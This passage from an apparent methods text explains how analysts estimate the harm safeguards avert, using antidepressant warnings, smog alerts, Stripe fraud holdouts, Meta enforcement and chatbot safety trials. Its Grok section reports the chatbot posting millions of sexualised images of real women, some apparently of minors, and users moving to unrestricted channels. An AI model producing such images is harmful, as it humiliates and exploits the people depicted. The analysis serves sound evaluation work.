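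The interruption is also hard to date. Regulators and newspapers had begun to warn about antidepressants before the FDA's boxed warning. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings*, a study of the Netherlands and Britain, found that antidepressant use changed in periods of intense press coverage, so a time series can't easily separate the effect of a warning from the effect of its coverage. According to *Duty to Warn*, a defence of the FDA's decision, young people with newly diagnosed depression also became more likely to receive psychotherapy. Because more than prescribing had changed, even a real rise in suicide attempts would not show that a lack of antidepressants had caused it.

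Lu's 31% is a shortfall against the trend projected from the years before the warnings, not a 31% fall from the level before them. Another analysis discussed in *Duty to Warn* estimated that prescriptions for depressed young people were 10% below the expected number by June 2007, and a third found that use had returned to its earlier level within five years. The changes were also temporary in the Netherlands and Britain, and use of the main class of antidepressants doubled over the decade. A series that stopped in 2006 would have missed the recovery.

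Reviewers disagree. Whitely, Raven and Jureidini (2020), in *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians*, say that opponents of the warning cited population studies misleadingly. A 2024 systematic review in Health Affairs, co-written by Lu and her earlier co-author Stephen Soumerai, gave most weight to studies with designs like Lu's. It concluded that the warnings had reduced care and had been followed by more poisonings and suicide deaths. Selecting studies for a strong design is sensible, but it does not make their outcome measures any better. There is good evidence that the warnings reduced prescribing for a few years, but only weak evidence that they raised or lowered the number of suicide attempts.

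### Grok's images in January 2026

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an X account that users can publicly ask to alter photographs. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Users then flooded the account with requests to undress real women and children. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the sexualised share at 65%, but it also counted images of men and children.

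On 8 January X limited image requests to users who pay for certain features. The following week it announced that Grok's account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that about half of a sample of 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal attire, and that the share was under 10% by 13–14 January.

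This is strong evidence that the restrictions changed what Grok posted on X. A fading fad would reduce requests, but there is no obvious reason for it to cut the revealing share of the images by four fifths in two weeks. Most of the first sample also came from before the surge, so the share was high even when requests were closer to normal. Conger and colleagues report that after the second restriction Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis, though it still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

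It is harder to say which restriction caused the fall. The second sample dates from about the time of the wider ban, when X had already been charging for access for several days. The fall may be due as much to a change in who could still make requests as to what Grok refused. Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had also started investigations, which may have made some users more careful. One sample from before the restrictions and one from after are too few to estimate a trend in the share, or a change in that trend.

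The *number* of images averted depends almost entirely on what would have happened to the surge without the restrictions. Grok posted about 35,000 images a day before the surge and 490,000 a day during it. Suppose that after the restrictions it went back to 35,000 a day and a tenth of them were revealing, whereas half would have been revealing without the restrictions. If the fad would have ended that same week anyway, the restrictions averted about 14,000 revealing images a day. If it would have continued at full strength, they averted about 240,000. X acted when the numbers were extreme, like a council that puts up a camera after a terrible year, so the smaller figure becomes more plausible with every week that passes. A segmented regression fitted to the days of the surge would not help, because it would project more images the further the line was extended.

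Both figures cover only X. The restrictions did not apply to Grok's own website and app, where AI Forensics, working with the magazine Wired, found that users could make far more explicit images, including full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January AI Forensics was still finding images made with Grok of people who appeared to be minors. Some of the users X turned away may have moved to the website and app, where people generate images in private and outside researchers cannot count them as they can count posts on X. Such displacement makes it hard to measure what AI safeguards achieve in general.

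Even a full count would not give the total harm, because some pictures do more harm than others. A bikini picture posted in reply to a woman's own photograph humiliates her in front of strangers. A nude picture on someone's phone may never reach her, or may reach everyone at her school. xAI could at least find out how many people moved from X to its website and app by comparing requests there before and after X began refusing such requests.

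## Comparing cases just above and just below a threshold

Many rules take effect at a numerical cutoff. Toronto's authorities issued a smog alert when they expected the air-quality index to reach 50, and in most American states a driver breaks the law at a blood-alcohol level of 0.08%. *Regression discontinuity* compares cases just below such a cutoff with cases just above it. The two groups should be nearly alike, except that the rule applies only to those above, so a jump in harm at the cutoff measures the rule's effect there.

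Let X be the score, c the cutoff and Y the harm, with the rule applying from c upwards. Then

$$\text{harm averted at } c = \lim_{x\uparrow c}E[Y\mid X=x]-\lim_{x\downarrow c}E[Y\mid X=x].$$

The first term is average harm as the score approaches the cutoff c from below. It substitutes for the missing Y(0) of the cases just above c. This works if, without the rule, average harm would not have jumped at c.

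### Drivers at the limit

The economist Benjamin Hansen used this design in 2015 and concluded that punishing drunk drivers makes them less likely to drive drunk again. The following figures are invented to illustrate the method. Without punishment, 12% of drivers who test at 0.08% would be caught again, and the share rises by 1 percentage point for every extra 0.01% of alcohol. Punishment lowers the share by 3 points.

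Drivers over the legal limit have an average blood alcohol level of 0.14%, and 15% of them are caught drunk driving again, compared with an average of 0.05% and 9% for drivers under the limit. Comparing the two groups makes punishment look harmful because heavier drinkers are more likely to be caught again. Right at the limit, where drivers on either side have drunk nearly the same amount, the share caught again falls from 12% just below to 9% just above, so punishment lowers it by 3 percentage points.

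Few drivers test at almost exactly 0.08%, so researchers need a window around the cutoff. If they use all drivers between 0.07% and 0.09%, and those drivers are spread evenly across that range, the average is 11.5% for drivers below the limit and 9.5% for drivers above it. The difference is only 2 points because the drivers above the limit had still drunk more. Researchers therefore fit a line on each side and compare the two lines at 0.08%. A wider window includes more drivers but relies more on the lines having the right shape.

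One check is whether anyone has manipulated the score. If police officers record 0.081% as 0.079% for drivers they like, there will be too many drivers just under the limit and too few just over it, and the two groups will no longer be alike. Imai, Nishida and Okamoto (2026), in *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs*, stress that the design fails only when people control their score precisely. Drivers who lower their score by drinking less don't invalidate it, because they can't aim for exactly 0.079%.

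The second check uses characteristics that the rule cannot have changed, such as a driver's age or earlier convictions. An analyst substitutes each one for Y in the formula and should find no jump.

### Toronto's smog alerts

Toronto's air pollution alerts, announced online and in the news, advised people to do less outdoors but didn't require them to do anything. Hong Chen and colleagues followed about 2.6 million residents from 2003 to 2012. According to Public Health Ontario's *Air pollution alerts without enforceable actions may be inadequate* (2018), they estimated that alerts cut emergency visits for asthma by about 25%, or 4.73 per million people per day, which is about 12 visits a day among the people in the study. They found no effect on deaths from heart or lung disease, or on hospital visits for heart disease and strokes.

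Nobody can set a day's pollution index at 49 instead of 51, so manipulation is not much of a concern. But the alerts depended on forecasts, which were sometimes wrong. In ten years, the index passed the trigger on 41 days and the authorities issued alerts on 62, so at least 21 alerts came on days when the index stayed below the trigger. On other days, the index passed the trigger but the authorities issued no alert.

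Crossing the line therefore made an alert more likely but not certain, which is called a *fuzzy* discontinuity. Researchers usually correct for this by dividing the change in harm at the line by the change in the chance of an alert. If crossing the line raises that chance from 20% to 70% and visits fall by 2 per million, each alert averts 4 visits per million.

The asthma result could be due to chance. UC San Diego's *New Research Studies Effectiveness of Air Quality Alert Programs in Canada* lists seven outcomes the researchers examined. If alerts had no effect and the outcomes were independent, the probability that at least one would look significant is about 30%, and Chen's team acknowledged that they could not rule out chance. Still, a benefit for asthma is plausible. The researchers suggest that people with heart disease may spend most of their time indoors anyway, so the advice would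 change little for them.

Alerts that trigger compulsory measures seem to do more. Dai, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Significant benefits of pollution alerts for cleaner air and better health*, studied 57 cities in northern China, where an alert can close factories and keep lorries off the roads. They estimated that alerts prevented about 54,000 premature deaths from 2018 to 2022. They trained a model on days without alerts, used it to predict what pollution would have been on alert days without the alerts, and calculated the deaths from the difference, so they did not use a cutoff. Leaving out the alert days removed severe smog from the training data, and the result depends on their correction for that. The study is good evidence that closing factories cleans the air, but the number of deaths prevented is much less certain than their margin of 6,000 implies.

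Emergency visits can also be a misleading measure of harm. *Heat alerts and emergency department utilization* (Luque-García, Enaworu and colleagues, 2026) found 2.1% more visits in San Diego on days with a heat advisory, after adjusting for temperature (95% interval 0.4% to 3.9%). Those days may have been worse in ways that temperature did not capture, or the advisories may have persuaded sick people to go to hospital instead of staying at home. Comparing days just above and just below a cutoff would help with the first problem but not the second.

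### Purchases just under the limit

When people do control their score precisely, the pile-up below the cutoff spoils the comparison, but it also shows how many of them are avoiding the rule. *Bunching analysis* measures this pile-up. The analyst divides the scores into narrow bins, fits a smooth curve to the counts away from the cutoff, and extends the curve through the gap. If n is the actual count in a bin and n̂ is the count on the curve, the excess is

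$$B=\sum_{\text{bins just below } c}(n_j-\hat n_j).$$

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *Discretion at the Margin*, applied this to public purchasing in Colombia. Officials can use a quick procedure for small purchases but must use a more demanding one above a certain value. In the last 5% below that limit, the records contain about seven times as many purchases as the smooth curve predicts, an excess of 49,631.

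A preference for round numbers could make budgets pile up at a limit of 40 million pesos even if the limit had no legal effect. Colombia's limits help test this explanation because they depend on the minimum wage, which changes every January. For a public body in the lowest budget band, the small-purchase limit was 36.4 million pesos in 2024 and 39.9 million in 2025. The pile-up moved with the limit each year, while the smaller spikes at round numbers stayed where they were. When Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño used the previous year's cutoff, the excess disappeared. Public bodies also bunched at the limit for their own budget band, but hardly at all at the limits for other bands.

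Purchases with no value limit provide another test. Consulting contracts showed no excess at the higher limit, above which other contracts need an open tender. Some other kinds of purchase without a limit showed a small excess, which suggests that about a tenth of the main effect comes from officials using the legal limit as a convenient number.

Purchases that would otherwise have been slightly above a limit explain only part of the excess below it. At the small-purchase limit, the shortfall in purchases up to 50% above the limit accounts for only 31% of the excess. Officials may also have split large purchases or moved others in from different procedures, though the researchers found little sign of splitting.

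A project that stays under the limit on paper may not stay small. Of the contracts that officials had adjusted to fit under the higher limit, 46% later grew past it through additions, which Colombian law allows. The adjusted contracts had also attracted about half as many bidders as contracts just above the limit. An excess of cases just below a cutoff can therefore reflect paperwork alone, which averts no harm, rather than real restraint, such as a driver stopping after one drink.

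### A prize for the top 15%

Even a valid estimate of the jump at a threshold can leave out much of a rule's effect. A drink-driving limit also affects people who are never punished, because they drink less to stay under it. Some who would have tested at 0.09% now test at 0.05%, and some who would have tested at 0.15% now test at 0.10%. If the limit makes drivers on both sides of it more careful, comparing the two groups cannot detect the increase in care common to both.

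Imai and colleagues separate these effects using a scholarship experiment in Malawi. Some pupils could win about $10 if they scored in the top 15% on an exam in June 2015, while others, chosen at random, had no such offer. The outcome was a test the following March. At the cutoff,

$$\text{total effect}=\underbrace{(\text{just above}-\text{just below})}_{\text{winning the prize}}+\underbrace{(\text{just below}-\text{no offer})}_{\text{living under the rule}}.$$

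Regression discontinuity estimates only the first part. To estimate the second, researchers compare pupils who narrowly missed the prize with pupils of the same exam rank who had no offer. This comparison assumes that the offer did not change how pupils ranked against one another, though Imai and colleagues also give a version that allows some changes in rank.

For sixth-graders, winning the prize raised later scores by 0.42 on the study's scale, but being subject to the rule lowered them by 1.11, for a net fall of 0.69. Someone who saw only the jump at the cutoff would have recommended the programme. Imai and colleagues suspect that such a high cutoff discouraged pupils who thought they had no chance.

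These estimates are uncertain. The 95% interval for the total effect runs from −1.26 to 0.89, so the programme may have made no difference overall. The interval for winning the prize, 0.60 to 3.02, does not contain the estimate of 0.42 because it includes a bias correction that the estimate leaves out. With another reasonable choice of window, the effect of the prize is not statistically significant. But the argument holds whatever happened in Malawi, because the usual method would not reveal the second effect if it existed.

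### Training compute as a cutoff

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model could pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. American rules have used 10²⁶, starting with a 2023 executive order that has since been revoked. An analyst might try to compare the harm from models just above and just below one of these thresholds.

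Developers have far more control over compute than drivers have over a breath test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, estimates that a developer typically knows one to three weeks before the main training run starts that it will cross the threshold. The developer can also stop early. Heim and Koessler (2024), in a paper also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 5,300 chips would reach a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about ten weeks, and a developer on course to exceed it by 1% could stay under it by stopping a day early.

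Heim and Koessler reply that a developer who avoids the rule by training with less compute will generally get a less capable model. This is persuasive for a developer planning to use 5 × 10²⁵ operations, who would have to give up four fifths of them. But a developer planning to use 1.1 × 10²⁵ would give up only 9%, and regression discontinuity would compare exactly this kind of model.

That developer might also recover the loss later. Heim and Koessler cite evidence that improvements after the main training run can increase capability as much as using 5 to 20 times more compute, although fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to total compute. The EU counts fine-tuning done before release, but a model could still become much more capable while staying just under the threshold, just as a Colombian contract can grow after the award.

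Outside researchers would also struggle to tell which side of the line a model is on. Erben and colleagues note that there is no standard way to measure training compute across different kinds of models, and many developers publish no figure. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted 70 notable base models released in 2023 and had compute figures for only 44. If the available estimates are often 20% too high or too low, some models that appear to be just below the line are really above it, and vice versa. The share of models covered by the law then rises gradually across the *estimated* line instead of jumping, so the jump in harm disappears too. The figures developers give the Commission would be better, if researchers could see them. Even then, the cutoff would be fuzzy, because the Commission can also classify a model below the line as a systemic risk.

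The small number of models is an even bigger problem. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that in April 2025 there were about 30 public models above 10²⁵ and 2 above 10²⁶. If the 30 were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, only about one would be within 10% of 10²⁵. The paper's median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10²⁵. If those were spread the same way over a hundredfold range, only three or four would be that close.

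Some laws also set a revenue threshold for companies, which shrinks the sample further. Under these laws, crossing the compute threshold changes nothing for a firm below the revenue threshold, so the analyst would have to drop that firm's models.

Even with hundreds of models, it would be hard to say how much harm each one caused. A fraudster may write a message with one model and translate it with another, and the victim won't know about either. Counting serious-incident reports would not help, because the duty to report raises the count on one side of the threshold, as with California's law. It would be better to compare something outsiders can measure in the same way for every model, such as how often the model helps with a dangerous request. This comparison would estimate the law's effect on safeguards, but not the harm averted.

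The incentive problem can also make this comparison understate a law's effect. Suppose each model near the threshold would contribute to 50 frauds a year without the law. Developers above the threshold add safeguards that reduce this to 30. Developers below it expect their next model to cross, so they add most of the same safeguards now, and their models contribute to 35. The difference is only 5 frauds per model, but the law has averted 20 for each model above the threshold and 15 for each one below it. The comparison would also understate the effect if a company used the same safeguards for all its models.

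In any case, the estimate would apply only at the cutoff. The law's supporters care most about the most capable models, and the effect of an extra evaluation at 10²⁵ operations is weak evidence of its effect on a model trained with 100 times as many.

Bunching analysis does not require measuring harm, and it could at least show whether developers keep models below the threshold. Kumar and Manning mention that the rules might discourage companies from releasing models above the thresholds. But they fitted their forecasts to data from 2017 to 2023, before the EU's duties applied, so their figures cannot show whether this has happened. Heim and Koessler's case against avoidance cannot show this either, because it is based on incentives and does not include a count of models near the threshold.

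Such a count would cover very few cases, whereas the Colombian study had 167,349 purchases within 50% of the small-purchase limit. If a smooth curve predicts one AI model in the last 10% below 10²⁵, finding four would be suspicious, since chance would produce four or more only about 2% of the time. But errors in the compute estimates could easily move two of those four above the threshold. Internal plans showing a developer shortening a training run would be more convincing.

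A change in the cutoff would help, as it did in Colombia. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's cutoff to 10²⁶, because the present one covers too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. If models had been clustering just under 10²⁵ and stopped doing so after the change, a likely explanation would be that developers had been avoiding the law. A new cluster just under 10²⁶ would be harder to interpret, because American rules have also used that number.

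## Withholding a safeguard at random

A bank that refuses a suspicious payment never learns whether the customer was a thief, and a chatbot company never learns what a user would have done with an answer its model refused to give. More effective safeguards leave less evidence of the harm they prevent. Comparing cases on either side of a filter's cutoff helps estimate the harm averted in borderline cases, but it reveals little about the cases that looked most dangerous.

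The operator can recover some of the evidence by letting a few suspicious cases through. A *holdout* is a randomly chosen share of users, content or transactions for which the operator withholds or delays a safeguard. The operator can use the outcomes of the held-out cases to estimate what would have happened to the others without the safeguard, as when the fire service drew lots among the eight towns.

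### Letting fraud through on purpose

Stripe processes online payments for businesses and scores each payment for fraud risk. In a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Michael Manapat, then a manager at Stripe, described what goes wrong without a holdout. In his example, the filter blocks every payment that scores above 50. A year later, the company trains a new model on the payments that went through, and the new model does much worse. Manapat attributes this mainly to the old filter having kept so much fraud out of the data, though thieves also adapt.

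The simplest remedy is to let through a random 5% of the risky payments and wait about two months for cardholders to dispute the fraudulent ones. Manapat illustrates this with a hypothetical example of a million payments.

| Score | Payments | Allowed through | Fraudulent among those allowed | Estimated fraud in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
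| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80,000 |

Each released payment represents 20 risky ones, so 4,000 frauds among the 5,000 imply about 80,000 among the 100,000, give or take 1,100 at 95% confidence. Adding the 10,000 frauds that scored below 50 brings the total to about 90,000, of which the filter finds 80,000, or 89%. The filter also wrongly flags about 20,000 payments from honest customers.

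While the holdout runs, the filter blocks only 95,000 of the risky payments. It therefore stops about 76,000 frauds and lets through the 4,000 needed for the estimate.

Releasing a flat 5% wastes some of that price. A payment that scores 99 is almost certainly fraudulent, so the company learns little by releasing it, whereas one that scores 51 could easily be honest. Stripe therefore releases more payments just above the cutoff and very few near 100. (Manapat imagines a risk team granting a budget of $10,000 a month for deliberate fraud.) The released payments are then no longer typical of the flagged ones. *Inverse-probability weighting* corrects for this by dividing each outcome by its chance of being observed:

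$$\text{harm without the safeguard}\approx\sum_{i\ \text{allowed}}\frac{Y_i}{p_i}.$$

Y is the harm that payment i causes, and p is the chance that the company would allow it, which is 1 for payments below the cutoff. Suppose a payment would cause harm Y and has a one in five chance of being allowed. It adds nothing to the sum four times in five and 5Y one time in five, so on average it adds Y. This works only if the company records p at the time and never sets it to zero for a kind of payment it wants to count.

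The weights also let a company compare any number of filters, including cutoffs it has never used. In Manapat's smallest example, four payments went through. Two scored below 50, one honest and one fraudulent, and each has a weight of 1. An honest payment between 50 and 62 has a weight of 4, and a fraudulent one at 65 has a weight of 5. The cutoff of 50 therefore stops an estimated 5 of the 6 fraudulent payments, but also 4 of the 5 honest ones. A cutoff of 62 would stop the same fraudulent payments and no honest ones.

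Very large weights make the estimates unstable. If Stripe releases one in 10,000 of the payments that score 100, a single fraud among them counts as 10,000 frauds. When the company first tracked its filter over a moving 90-day window, the estimate jumped whenever such a payment entered or left. Repeated attempts are also a problem because they are not independent. A thief whose card fails may try it ten more times. Manapat advises releasing or blocking the whole checkout session together, which makes the cases closer to independent.

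Even a perfect estimate from a small holdout measures the filter's effect only while the filter still screens nearly all other payments. Thieves who know about the filter may not bother to try, and more of them would come if Stripe switched it off completely. The estimate does not include these deterred frauds, so it can understate the harm the filter averts. It can also overstate that harm, because a thief whom Stripe turns away may go to a shop that uses another payment company.

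### Delaying enforcement for seven days

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses holdouts to measure how much its enforcement reduces hate speech and other content that breaks its rules. It delays action on the held-out posts by at most seven days, and it never delays action on severe violations such as child exploitation images.

The holdout therefore measures the effect of acting immediately instead of up to a week later. Suppose a hateful post would get 1,000 views if it stayed up for good, 900 of them in the first week, and that immediate removal would limit it to 100. A seven-day holdout would produce an estimate of 800 views averted, but removal actually averts 900. The difference is small for posts that spread quickly and then fade, as many do on X, but large for a page that recruits members over several months. The holdout provides no information about severe violations, because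 none of them are held out.

Facebook has also planned to add protection for a few users at random. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a leaked internal post, describes a month-long test in most of the countries in Facebook's top "at-risk" tier, excluding the United States. Three changes would be tested on 3% of users, with another 1% as the control group. One would slow posts that were moving quickly from user to user, another would demote posts that had already passed through at least two reshares, and the third would stop using predictions of further resharing to rank posts. The team wanted to know which change would best reduce inflammatory content in a crisis, because fact-checkers and automated detection missed a lot in these countries. In the comments, a colleague noted that some of the existing evidence came only from the United States.

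Such a test can measure how much inflammatory content each group sees, but it can't easily measure violence. Users in all the groups live in the same streets, and a mob stirred up by a rumour can attack people in any of them. To estimate the violence averted, Facebook would have to randomise whole towns or regions, leaving far fewer units to compare.

### When a gradual launch is an experiment

In a *staged rollout*, a company gives a safeguard to a growing share of users until everybody has it. Companies launch features this way to catch faults early. A staged rollout is also an experiment if the company chooses at random who goes first and records who was in each group, and the analyst compares the groups over the same days. The users still waiting are then the holdout.

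If the company starts with volunteers or its riskiest accounts instead, the comparison is likely to be confounded. Outsiders also need to know who was in which group. They did not have this information for Change.org's early tests of its AI writing tool.

A random order can still mislead an analyst who pools the stages. Suppose a useless safeguard reaches 10% of users in a quiet week and 90% in a busy one. Harm affects 10 users per million in the first week and 30 per million in the second, with or without the safeguard. Pooling the two weeks gives 28 harms per million with the safeguard and 12 without it, because most of the protected users' time falls in the busy week. Comparing users within each week gives the correct effect of zero, as does weighting each user by one over the chance of being in their group that week.

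### Emergency measures in the control group

Even with random assignment, the result depends on what else the operator is doing to the groups, as a dispute over Facebook's feed during the 2020 American election illustrates.

Academics working with Meta ran several experiments on users who had agreed to take part. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave randomly chosen users a feed with the newest posts first from 24 September to 23 December 2020, while a control group kept Facebook's ranking algorithm. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the control group, so the algorithm looked like a safeguard. Political polarisation did not differ significantly between the groups.

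Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, points out that the algorithm could still affect what people with the chronological feed saw, because they saw posts from friends whose own feeds used it. This is a form of interference. The volunteers were also unusual. In a related experiment that removed reshared posts, only 1.3% of the people who saw the invitation took part, and the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average American user. The researchers adjusted by weighting the volunteers to resemble the wider population.

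Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) raised a more serious objection in a letter to the journal *Science*, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* They noted that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its news feed around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, so the control group had an unusually protective algorithm for part of the experiment. In a separate set of Facebook data, they found that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election.

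A rough calculation suggests how much this matters. If the untrustworthy share of the chronological feed is set at 100, the control group's share was 59.1, or 41% lower. If the emergency measures cut the control group's share by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been 59.1/0.76, or about 78, without them. The ordinary algorithm would then show 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. But only 51 of the experiment's 91 days came on or after election day. If the cut applied only on those days, the ordinary algorithm would show about 32% less.

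This assumes that the measures caused the whole fall and did not affect the chronological feed. The two studies also define untrustworthy content differently, and Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that a surge of election misinformation could have affected their estimate. The ordinary algorithm probably reduced exposure to untrustworthy sources, but by less than the published figure.

Jackson (2024) reports in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* that Guess and colleagues stand by their process and results. They say they cautioned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested, and their article acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. They are right that the randomisation was sound. The groups differed by 40.9% that autumn, but the baseline was Facebook with some emergency measures in place, which most readers would not take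 "the algorithm" to mean.

Outsiders can't make a precise correction, because Meta has not published the full list of measures or their dates. A leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write describes 12 of the 63. Facebook turned several off in late November or December and back on after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January. Withholding the emergency measures from a random group would have given a direct estimate of their effect, but only Meta could have done that. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, explains that real-world experiments on a platform's features generally need the platform's cooperation, which is rare.

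### Forty-seven million users in each group

Holdouts work well for fraud because fraud is common. For rarer harms, the number of users becomes the main obstacle. Let p₀ be the chance that a user suffers the harm without the safeguard and p₁ the chance with it. The number of users needed in each of two equal groups is about

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_0-p_1)^2}.$$

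The z's set how much chance error the researchers will accept. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, the first factor is (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85. For a safeguard that halves a harm of one per million users a year,

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\times 1.5\times10^{-6}}{(0.5\times10^{-6})^2}\approx 47\text{ million}.$$

A harm of one per billion requires a thousand times as many users, or 47 billion per group, which is several times the world's population. Smaller effects also require much larger groups. If the safeguard cuts the one-per-million harm by 10% instead of half, each group needs about 1.5 billion users.

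Companies usually prefer to leave only a small share of users unprotected. With a 1% holdout, the protected group is so large that its rate can be estimated almost exactly, and the holdout needs only about 32 million users. But the service would then need 3.2 billion users in total.

A study that randomises only the suspicious cases, as Stripe does, still has to draw on just as many users. Suppose a chatbot company flags one user in 10,000, and all the harm occurs among those it flags. The harm rate among them is then one in 100, so about 4,700 flagged users per group are enough. But finding that many takes 94 million users, the same total as before. This is because the calculation depends on the number of harms. To detect a halving, the researchers need roughly 47 people to come to harm in the unprotected group and 24 in the protected one, however they choose the groups.

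Researchers need fewer users if they measure something more common that tends to precede the harm. OpenAI says that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, as reported in KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self-harm*. Researchers would need about 31,000 users per group to detect a halving of that share. But a safeguard that made users feel judged could halve the number who mention suicide without helping any of them, so the researchers would also need evidence that the harm falls when these signs become less common.

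### Tests of chatbot safeguards

The clearest published randomised test of a chatbot safeguard involved nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics pupils in Turkey, in three groups (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*). According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, one group practised with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, another used a version with input from teachers that gave hints instead of answers, and the control group had no AI.

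Pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than the control group but scored 17% lower on a test taken without the chatbot, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Those with the safeguarded version solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well as the control group on the test. The safeguards therefore averted nearly all of the loss caused by the ordinary chatbot, but pupils learned no more than they would have with no chatbot. The trial could measure harm directly because every pupil took the test and the loss was large.

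Mental-health chatbots are harder to test. *SAGE* (2026) describes trials of different instructions for one such chatbot, each compared with a control version running at the same time. One set of instructions shortened conversations and had an acceptable effect on how many users came back, but the researchers rejected it because it made sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, about five times as common as in the control. Safety violations, such as mishandling a suicidal user, were far rarer, occurring in no more than 0.04% of messages in the versions they adopted. Detecting a drop from 0.04% to 0.02% would take about 118,000 messages per group, and more in practice because messages from the same user are not independent.

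Other experiments measure what people think of safeguards. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) assigned participants benign or malicious motives and varied how the chatbot refused their requests. This can show which refusals annoy people, but not whether a refusal makes someone abandon a crime, because the participants were only playing a role. *Safety Nudges* (2026) reports on 45 frequent chatbot users who used a browser extension that flagged worrying responses for two weeks. Nearly all said it made them more aware of possible harms, but the effects on their trust and behaviour were mixed.

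Companies have far more users, but they often report how the model behaves instead of what happens to people. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an update reduced responses falling short of OpenAI's standards by 65% to 80%. *GPT-5 sensitive conversations* compares the August and October versions of the model on test sets. OpenAI built the new mental-health tests around cases that earlier models had handled badly, so the error rates do not represent ordinary use, as the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* acknowledges. These results are good evidence that the model responds differently. To find out whether fewer users came to harm, OpenAI would have to release the update to users in random order and track what happened to them, which would create privacy problems.

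### What a model adds and what a safeguard removes

Some randomised trials compare people who have an AI model with people who don't. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the largest such trial in a biology laboratory, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that scientists use to carry genes. Half the participants had only the internet, while the others also had the leading models of mid-2025, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

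Four of the 77 people with the models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The models may still have helped, since the group that had them was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis suggests that the models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Experts had forecast completion rates of 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

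The trial is sometimes relevant to safeguards, but it estimates something else. If Y is the chance of completing the tasks,

$$\begin{aligned}\text{what the model adds}&=Y(\text{model, no safeguard})-Y(\text{internet only}),\\ \text{what the safeguard removes}&=Y(\text{model, no safeguard})-Y(\text{model with safeguard}).\end{aligned}$$

If a safeguarded model is at least as useful as the internet alone, the safeguard can't remove more help than the model adds. The trial therefore helps set an upper limit on what safeguards could have averted among novices in mid-2025, although the limit is uncertain because the trial's interval is wide. The trial provides much less evidence about experts or newer models.

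Measuring the safeguard's effect would require a third group that used the same models with the classifiers switched on and was allowed to try to get round them, as a real attacker would. If 6% of people succeeded without the classifiers, detecting a halving of that rate would require about 750 people per group, roughly ten times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

### Who goes without protection

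When Stripe releases a fraudulent payment, a business loses money that Stripe could refund. Hong and colleagues had approval from an ethics board and written consent from every participant. The volunteers in the election experiments had also agreed to take part. But when a platform leaves a threatening post up for a week, it can't ask permission from the person under threat, who may not have an account. The same problem arises with most misuse of AI, because the user who bypasses a safeguard is rarely the person harmed.

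Meta defends its holdouts by saying that testing is standard in the industry and helps it direct its efforts where they do the most good. This argument is reasonable when nobody knows whether a safeguard works, because an untested safeguard may be useless or harmful to everyone who has it. Medical researchers call this uncertainty equipoise and rely on it to justify giving some patients a placebo. The argument is a weaker defence of the leaked Facebook plan, which already described all three changes as having "proven effects" on misinformation. But Facebook did not yet know which change would work best in those countries, and the control group would have had no less protection than the 96% of users outside the test.

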